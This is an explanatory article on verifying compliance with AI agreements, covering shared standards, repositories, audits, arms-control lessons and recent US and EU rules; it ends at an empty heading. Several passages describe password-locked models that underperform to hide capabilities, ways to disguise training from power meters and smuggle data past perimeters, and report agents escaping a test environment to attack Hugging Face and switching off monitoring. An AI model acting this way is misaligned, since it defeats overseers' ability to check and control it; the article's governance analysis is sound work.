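# Verifying compliance with AI agreements: shared standards, common repositories and third-party audits

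## What it means to verify an AI agreement

Verifying an AI agreement means gaining justified confidence that another party is keeping an agreed rule about how it develops, tests or releases artificial intelligence. The parties can be states, companies, or a company and its regulator. Most rules under discussion concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Researchers have proposed three tools for checking compliance. Shared standards are agreed written specifications of what a developer must do or measure, and how. Common repositories are stores of tests, code or records that every party can read and check. In third-party audits, an independent body with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims and practices.

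AI agreements need verification because of competition. A developer that spends three months testing a model before release loses ground to a rival that only says it is testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares the position of states to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It argues that an agreement will probably change little if nobody can detect cheating. Companies face the same incentive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites press reports that leading AI companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety and rushed products to market.

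### The origin of the idea

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders usually couldn't tell whether an organisation followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to go further and make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and for which someone can bring evidence and arguments. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop of people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and was written by researchers from some 30 institutions. The typical claims it lists vary in how precise they are. An outsider with the logs could show that a company had broken a promise to follow its specified data-handling protocols, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is too vague to disprove in this way.

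They gave three reasons for wanting claims that can be checked. People affected by AI should be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Users, legislators and civil society can demand more of developers when they can check those claims. And developers who cannot check one another's claims may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage.

Several of the ten recommendations made by Brundage and colleagues are early versions of instruments now under discussion, including a task force on third-party auditing, audit trails that record how a system was developed, and security features in AI chips. They also borrowed from nuclear and aviation safety the practice of splitting an assurance into a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. The argument is easy to forget. For example, a log that shows a low score on a test of dangerous skills is evidence, but somebody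 still has to argue that the log came from the model on sale and that the test measures the skill. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Later writers applied the idea to governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other is complying with a bilateral agreement. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, for lessons that might apply to AI.

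### Neighbouring terms

Most of the vocabulary of verification comes from arms control. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, provides the standard definition of verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply. Monitoring is the narrower task of collecting that information, through a satellite, a camera or an inspector. For example, metering a data centre's power use is monitoring, while concluding from that record and others that the centre trained no model above an agreed size is verification. Usage varies, and Harack and colleagues use "verification" to include reporting and monitoring too.

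An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, while verification checks whether a promise was kept. A developer that promised only to run a test and publish the score has complied once it does both, even if the score is frightening.

Enforcement begins after someone has judged whether a party complied. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA looks for breaches but leaves punishment to states, mostly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Some proposed devices would both verify and enforce, such as a chip that detects forbidden work and blocks it.

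Brundage and colleagues use "trust" to mean confidence based on evidence about a party's claims, whereas in everyday use it often means reliance without proof. In their sense, verification is a way to earn trust. It also changes who has to be trusted. Someone who relies on an audit no longer has to believe the developer, but does have to believe the auditor and whoever made the auditor's tools.

### Parties and kinds of agreement

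Verifying an AI agreement involves a party that makes a promise, a party that relies on it, and a party that checks whether it is kept. Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security: the Prover, who tries to show compliance (perhaps falsely), and the Verifier, who examines the evidence. The relying party may do its own checking, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with each other's missiles, or leave it to a body such as the IAEA. One party can also have several roles. A government that has signed a treaty relies on its counterpart, may check its counterpart's compliance, and must also show that private companies on its own soil are complying.

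Who can act on a breach depends largely on the form of the agreement. A treaty binds states, and usually no higher authority can force them to comply. Brundage and colleagues observe that states in arms control generally rely on reciprocity, so a state that violates an agreement can expect others to do the same. An industry pledge is a public promise by companies. Customers, competitors and journalists can hold companies to it, but courts often cannot. Companies or regulators draft the detailed measures in a code of practice, companies sign it, and a regulator may accept adherence as a sign that a signatory meets a law. Domestic law binds a developer whether or not it has promised anything, and a regulator or court can penalize a breach.

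Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects that one technical system could serve company standards, national law and treaties, which would reduce the cost to companies. It is more plausible that all three could use the same technology than that they could rely on the same level of assurance. Harack concedes that hardware protections good enough for commercial secrets might not withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them.

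Some promises cannot be verified by any of the four forms of checking, whoever makes them. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, because a rule can be verified only if it concerns something that leaves evidence another party could, at least in theory, observe. A pledge such as "We intend to develop AI safely" may help to build a norm, but an inspector could not establish that it had been broken.

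### Code, weights and fingerprints

What leaves evidence, in the case of AI, is mostly software. Programmers write source code, lines of text that other programmers can read. A computer does not act on that text as it stands. Other software translates it into machine instructions, and the running program is the result. A reader who has approved the source code has therefore not yet learnt what a distant machine is running. (Some hardware can issue a signed statement about the software it is running, which engineers call attestation.)

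Much of an AI model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them. Two models with identical code can behave quite differently because their weights differ. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do by examining its weights, so developers and outside testers run evaluations, in which they give the model questions or tasks and score its responses.

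A file of weights is too big to compare by eye, so engineers compare hashes instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula produces 64 characters, whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Because the hash does not disclose the weights, a developer can publish the hash of a secret model today and show next year that the file it hands to an inspector is the same one. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and Harack's proposed scheme for rival states depends on it.

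A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer uses the secret key to produce a signature for one exact message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the message. Neither the hash nor the signature proves that the contents are true. A signed test report may still be a lie, but the signature identifies who vouched for it.

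### Four links and an invented case

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, promise each other not to release a model before it passes a named test. The test has 200 questions on making biological weapons, and a model passes if it answers fewer than 20 correctly. Neither company can rely on the other without four things: a standard that turns the promise into a claim someone can check, a repository that specifies which test and model the claim refers to and keeps the record, an audit that gathers the evidence, and someone who acts on the result.

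Without the standard, Alder might run the test with its safety filters on and Birch with the filters off. Birch might also give a preview to 500 business customers and not count that as a release. Each company could then say in good faith that it kept its word and the other did not. Arms control has a long record of such disputes. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces many early ones between the United States and the Soviet Union to vague treaty language.

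Companies that share a standard but no repository agree on the rule but can lose track of the models, tests and results. For example, an auditor watches Alder's model pass the test in March. Alder adjusts the weights in April to make the model more helpful and starts selling it in May. Unless somebody recorded a hash in March, the auditor has no simple way to tell whether the model on sale is the one that passed. Scher and Thiergart count making sure that the correct model is evaluated among the main difficulties of the field. The test can also change if each company keeps its own copy of the 200 questions, and a company could hide failures by running the test ten times and reporting only the best score.

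A repository without an audit might hold Birch's signed statement that its model answered 12 questions correctly, together with a hash and a date. That record shows that Birch made the claim and has not changed it since, but Birch may have run the test on a weaker model, or not at all. To check the claim, someone independent has to run the test, or watch it run, on the model file that matches the hash.

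Suppose finally that the auditor does this and finds that the model Birch released answers 60 questions correctly, but no one has the job of responding. If Alder never learns of the result, it goes on keeping a promise that Birch has broken. If it does learn, its only remedy is to break the promise too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats the institutions that enforce rules and settle disputes as a separate component of an AI agreement, alongside the rules and the technical mechanisms, but analyzes only the mechanisms. Baker and colleagues also leave enforcement mostly aside, as do Scher and Thiergart, so these studies cover how to find a breach in much more depth than how to respond to one.

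Even with thorough checking, both companies can comply in full and still release dangerous models if the 200 questions measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that a model scored below a threshold from determining whether the threshold serves the policy behind it, which requires a different analysis.

### Missed violations, false accusations and deterrence

A Verifier can miss a violation or accuse an innocent party. A missed violation leaves the breach in place and does further harm because, as UNIDIR and VERTIC warn, the violator may use the system to get itself declared compliant. A false accusation punishes a party that did nothing wrong and gives it a reason to leave the agreement.

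Stricter checking tends to miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, and false alarms can outnumber real findings even when the auditors are good. Suppose auditors examine 200 releases, of which 10 break a rule. They catch 8 of these but also wrongly flag 19 of the 190 compliant releases, or one in ten, so 19 of their 27 accusations are false. The share of false accusations rises as violations become rarer, even if the auditors are just as skilled.

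A flag is therefore better treated as the start of an inquiry than as a verdict. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of computing clusters, and partial penalties. Even a clear observation can leave room for dispute. In the early 1980s, the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward. The Soviet government replied that this radar was for tracking objects in space, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made it legal. It eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf, who recount the episode, think that compliance findings are almost always a matter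 of judgement and that whether the parties resolve them often depends on politics.

Verification can work without catching every breach, because a would-be violator has to consider the chance of being caught. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *L* the loss on being caught, and *p* the probability of detection. Cheating is worthwhile on average only while (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so it stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is twice the gain, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also considers the cost of monitoring. In its model of two countries that pause frontier AI together, the agreement can hold only if each country's gain from the pause at least equals the cost of enough monitoring to make secret progress unattractive.

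If the chance of detection is one in three, a country that cheats anyway, because it miscalculates or is indifferent to punishment, escapes notice two times in three. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Paul Nitze, a US arms control adviser, told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States seeing some sign of it. In Gan's model, the time available for a response shrinks even while everyone complies, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A country six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but under six months if it started two years later.

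## Why compliance is harder to verify for software than for weapons

Nitze had high confidence about Soviet missiles in 1988 partly because a missile is a large metal object that is built in a factory and can't be duplicated without building another. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the inspection methods that grew out of such facts and asked which would work for AI. Some would, because training a large model also takes specialised equipment and big buildings. But a finished model is a file, and nuclear inspectors have never had to judge compliance from source code or weights, so their experience is of little help there.

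### A missile and a model compared

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and some later treaties on long-range ones, Washington and Moscow told each other how many missiles they had, of which types and at which bases. Inspectors then counted and measured them on site. At three missile assembly plants, the two countries also sent 30 monitors to live nearby and watch the exits. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few gates, where the monitors could measure or X-ray it without entering the plant. Monitors at the gates of a data centre would miss a model that left through a network cable.

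| What an inspector needs to know | Missile | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, at declared bases | They can count the files they see, which says nothing about other copies |
| Can its owner hide it? | With difficulty, since satellites watch bases and factories | Easily once training is over |
| Can its owner copy it? | Only by building another | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Can its owner alter it? | Slowly, and a new type needs flight tests | Within minutes, with no outward sign |
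| Can inspectors recognise it? | By size, markings and serial number | By its hash, though the hash does not show what the model can do |
| Can its owner show it safely? | Yes, with covers over the sensitive parts | Only if the inspector cannot copy the weights |

### Copies

Treaties limit the number of missiles because that limits how much the other side can fire. Counting model files sets no such limit, because the files are easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds one copy can't tell from it how many others exist.

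A hidden copy also gives off no signal. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

Most proposals therefore try to stop copies from leaving. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, and close monitoring of that centre. Harack and colleagues describe a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. This could involve cutting the centre off from every network, recording all traffic at the boundary, or encrypting whatever leaves with keys from both sides, so that neither side can read a stolen file alone. An operator might still smuggle information out in data that looks like noise, such as the last digits of timestamps. A perimeter also cannot recover copies made before it was in place, so it works best for models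 trained afterwards.

### Changes after an inspection, and the copy in use

A government developing a new type of missile has to test it in flight, and the other side can track the test by radar. An AI developer, however, can remove a safety filter or swap in different weights before an inspector reaches the site.

To detect tampering with nuclear material between visits, the IAEA keeps it in containers with tamper-evident seals or under its own cameras. If nobody has disturbed the seals or cameras, the agency can treat its last count as still correct. A matching hash similarly shows that a file hasn't changed. A mismatch doesn't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous, so somebody still has to judge it. Because developers correct their models often, either the inspector has to repeat the tests for every version or the parties have to agree in advance which changes are too small to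 matter. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which affect what it does.

A matching hash identifies only the file that the developer hands over. An inspector can examine a missile directly, but an inspector who tests a model over a network sees only its answers. The developer could run a compliant version for the inspector and another for customers. Engineers propose attestation as a remedy, and also re-running samples of recorded work to check whether the declared model gives the same outputs.

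Both remedies narrow the gap but require trust in something else. Harack and colleagues point out that a claim made by a computer can usually be trusted only as far as every layer beneath it can be, from the application and the operating system down to the chip and the factory that made it. A capable state with unrestricted physical access to a chip may be able to break its protections. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any system has weaknesses unless experts have scrutinised it intensely for years.

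They nevertheless reject the common view that digital claims are harder to verify than physical ones, since much of the world's commerce already relies on cryptography. They have a good case on the narrow matter of identity, because a forger can copy a serial number, but nobody can in practice produce a different file with the same hash if the hash function is secure.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

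Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make material for a bomb, but an inspector can measure the difference between the two products. An AI model may give the same explanation of how a virus spreads to a vaccine researcher and to someone planning an attack, so inspecting the output may not reveal how it will be used.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

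The chips are as versatile as the models. Harack and colleagues call computation universal (any suitable machine can do a given calculation) and fungible (one machine can stand in for another). A satellite photograph can therefore show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what it computes.

One remedy is to measure something that differs between uses, such as the power draw that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During a training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Answering users' questions produces no such regular pattern. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

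They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, this method also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

These figures come from a simulated data centre, and other loads with a similar cycle would also set off the meter. Even a perfect meter could only distinguish training from use, not a permitted training run from a banned one or the vaccine researcher from the attacker. Power metering helps inspectors decide where to look, but someone still has to examine the work itself to determine whether it complies.

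### What the code does not show

An inspector who can read a model's code still cannot tell from it what the weights will make the model do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment, developed for the intermediate-range missile treaty, that let inspectors tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off. It finds nothing similar for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

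Code can also hide a model's capabilities. Harack and colleagues describe training code that makes a model perform badly unless the user's question contains a password. Inspectors without the password would test the weak version and find nothing wrong. A close reading of the code, together with an automated search of the training data, might expose the password. Inspectors could also train small models with the same code on known data and use them to estimate how capable the large model should be. A large model that scored far below the estimate would be suspect.

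Evaluations are the main remedy, but they also only partly solve the problem. If Birch's model answers 60 of the 200 weapons questions correctly, it can clearly answer those 60. If it answers only 12 correctly, it may be unable to answer the rest, it may be deliberately underperforming, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

### Inspections that give away the secret

Testers can search more thoroughly for hidden abilities if they have the weights and training records, the information a developer or an army most wants to protect. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. How severe it is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much an inspection reveals beyond what the agreement requires, and how much the other side already knows from its own intelligence.

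The trade-off between verification and secrecy has damaged arms control before. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learnt about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks would have exposed biotechnology companies' trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that states have violated the convention.

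Under the New START treaty of 2010, the host country opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. AI inspections need stronger protection than this, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector who memorised every detail of a missile still could not launch it.

The tests can also leak secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that uses a secret test to check whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The result could reveal a weakness of the army that uses the model. If the Verifier shows its tests in advance to address this concern, the Prover can train the model to pass them.

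The proposed remedy is a data centre that both sides have checked and neither controls, which would run the tests and release only the results. No existing system fully achieves this. An approximation would reduce the trade-off considerably, but the Prover would still want assurance that the secret test code does only what the Verifier says it does, and would have the same worry about any program used to check that code.

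Ordinary visits to data centres should be easier to accept. An inspector walking between the racks would see the layout, machines and cabling, but Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that the inspector's unaided senses would reveal anything highly secret. A data centre's location may be sensitive if an army depends on its chips. Baker considers that manageable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

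### Proving that something did not happen

A country can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but to prove that it has none, it would have to account for every place where one might be. It would have the same difficulty proving that it had kept a promise not to train a model, copy it or use it for a forbidden purpose.

According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, which began about 50 years before the study. Yet Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those safeguards, and the IAEA failed to notice. Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to ones that the inspectors visited. Negotiators had designed the system for declared sites.

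After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, in agreements called Additional Protocols. No state is known to have built a secret plant to make nuclear fuel or bomb material while under one, but the protocols have not been tested much, since hardly any state under one is known to have pursued a weapon. Even with these powers, the IAEA takes a long time to become confident that a state is hiding nothing. In its report for 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both sets of safeguards in force.

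Harack and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the difficulty. One is for parties to declare what they have, which gives inspectors specific statements to test. If a government reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, inspectors can expose a lie by visiting one base, whereas a false national total is much harder to catch.

Inspectors can also look for omissions and contradictions. Syria told the IAEA it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Baker cites the episode as a sign that a credible cover story is hard to construct.

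The remaining approach, compute accounting, is to track an input that AI development requires. If a country has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors have verified what 95,000 of them are doing, at most 5,000 are free for anything else. Inspectors still can't prove that the country is doing no prohibited work, but they can put an upper limit on the chips available for it. That limit is correct only if the inspectors know about all of the country's chips.

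### What large training runs cannot easily hide

AI is easier to monitor than weapons in one respect, because large groups of AI chips use so much power. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A training run on 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can photograph data centres that large and the power lines that supply them.

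Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips, and that only three firms make the memory they need. Baker counts this concentration as an advantage over nuclear inspection, because uranium sources and processing plants are more spread out.

AI systems differ even more from cyber weapons, which someone can write on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training even a moderately significant AI system cost at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

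Even AI hardware can be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border cannot find them. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Satellites may miss smaller data centres, which are also easier to confuse with other buildings. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a developer could hide a data centre more easily in an ordinary industrial building than under the sea, where maintenance is very difficult.

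The research group Epoch AI used public documents and satellite images to locate facilities that held just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and inspectors should find more. Epoch AI also identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips, but not the owners of the other 4.5 million.

Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about agreements on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. That optimism depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a modest inspection system that they could strengthen later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's safeguards first covered only research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range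 missiles before they agreed to inspections of long-range ones.

That optimism applies to training large models, and hardly at all to models that already exist. Even for training, it weakens as developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer chips, because more of the forbidden training then fits into buildings that satellites cannot pick out. Harack and colleagues estimate that once a developer has released a model's weights, someone can make small changes to the model and run it on a small scale on consumer hardware for only thousands of dollars. A promise not to train a large model is therefore much easier to verify than a promise not to keep a copy of one.

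## Shared standards: turning a promise into something that can be checked

A promise not to train a large model is fairly easy to verify, but only once the parties have agreed what counts as large. New York's AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a company can't avoid the threshold by labelling the last part of training as fine-tuning. Promises about a model's behaviour take more work to define, because there is no agreed unit for how safely a model behaves.

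### The parts of a checkable claim

Anyone checking a promise needs to know who made it, which systems it covers and what property those systems must have. They also need a test that measures the property, a threshold for passing, a date, and a list of the evidence the company must hand over. A company could keep the promise "We test our models for dangerous biological knowledge" by testing one old model once, on questions it wrote itself, without showing anyone the answers.

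A gap in a standard's wording may go unnoticed until a company is about to fall short of it. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. It said xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The rule specified a test and a threshold, but xAI and its critics disagreed about which systems it covered. Gallagher thinks the exemption is backwards, since a model that carries out tasks by itself arguably poses more risk of escaping control than one that only chats.

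### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment on the safety of frontier models. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording of its four layers. Each company monitors its models, during training and in use, for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for break-ins to computer systems. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

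Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can attach conditions to foreign investments, calls both words unfalsifiable. The former official says any government lawyer would strike them from a CFIUS agreement, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. According to the article, the pact uses "will" only where the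 companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Near the end of the Accord, the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which most readers would take as a promise. But "this" includes having "robust internal controls", a phrase too vague to check. A company could claim to have such controls if one employee skimmed its logs once a week, and nothing in the Accord would prove the claim wrong.

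The first layer includes a duty to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The table shows that clause rewritten as a claim that can be checked, using invented figures.

| Part | In the Accord | In a checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each company | Each signatory and its subsidiaries |
| Which systems | "Their models" | Every model that can act on a network, released or not |
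| What property | No hacking or access "in unintended ways" | Stays out of every system that its written instructions forbid |
| Which test | None | A fixed set of 200 tasks, in each of which the quickest solution leads through a forbidden system |
| What threshold | None | Enters a forbidden system in fewer than 20% of the tasks |
| When | "During training and deployment" | Before the model first gets network access, and again after any change to its weights or safeguards |
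| What evidence | None | Scores, complete logs and a hash of the tested weights, all given to an outside tester |

The tasks are built to tempt the model, so a limit of 20% is less lax than it sounds, though a real standard might well set it lower. The rewritten clause also replaces "unintended" with "forbidden in writing", so that an inspector can check written instructions instead of having to infer what was intended.

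In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. The words "released or not" matter because a rule that covered only models on sale would not have applied to those models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards while it experiments with and trains its models.

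The logs also need protection, because a log that a model can edit is weak evidence about that model. OpenAI disclosed in the autumn that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House statement issued afterwards, quoted by CNA, gives them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

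These commitments differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can check them. On 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had already signed agreements in November with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and that it linked this work to the Accord. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company can hire one on time and receive the first report years later.

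The minimum standards are harder to check, because each company writes its own and has not promised to publish them. The board meeting is the hardest to check, because a company whose committee never met would still keep the commitment if it could show that it had aimed to hold a meeting.

### Rules that specify more

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the law behind it, the AI Act, binds them either way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each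 model before release. Signatories must generally bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of such models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and test models itself. Outsiders get far less, mainly summaries of the framework and the model reports. Signatories have to publish these summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

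California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the division of labour under the act, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify what they claim.

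The law therefore allows enforcement of whatever a company has chosen to promise. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, commits it to placing every new model in a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks in the EU Code. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and accused the company of at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It describes the May framework as an explanation of how its practices match specific regulations.

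The Midas Project could make this accusation without inside access because the framework was precise enough to compare with what OpenAI published. The published documents contain no tiers, but OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without disclosing them. Whether that would satisfy the law depends on how a court reads the framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists a 72-hour deadline for critical incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report some incidents to the state within 24 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with a new state office and send it summaries, currently every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from models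 they use internally. Unlike a rule tied to release dates, this requirement would cover experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face. The public can also report incidents to the office, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) notes that the office must publish an annual report. A similar Illinois law, which takes effect the same day, also requires independent compliance audits.

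The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, a procedure for assessing risks and impacts, internal audits and regular management reviews. Its companion from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. Both are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them compulsory. A certificate shows that an accredited body found the procedures in place. It covers only the management system, so a company could hold one and still release a model that helps people build weapons, provided it had followed its own procedure in deciding to do so.

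| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whether a company has announced an auditor and a process for its controls |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Published summaries |
| SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Whether a framework exists, and whether public documents match it |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The same, plus the state's annual report |
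| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Whether a certificate exists, and what it covers |

None of these rules sets a limit on what a model may do. The EU Code comes closest, since it lists the risks and describes how to assess them, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Checking compliance with any of these rules therefore mostly means checking whether a company has met standards it set for itself.

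Regulators can in principle see more than outsiders, but they too depend on the company's cooperation. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also alleges the company withheld the full set of incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the matter. The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

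### A score close to the limit

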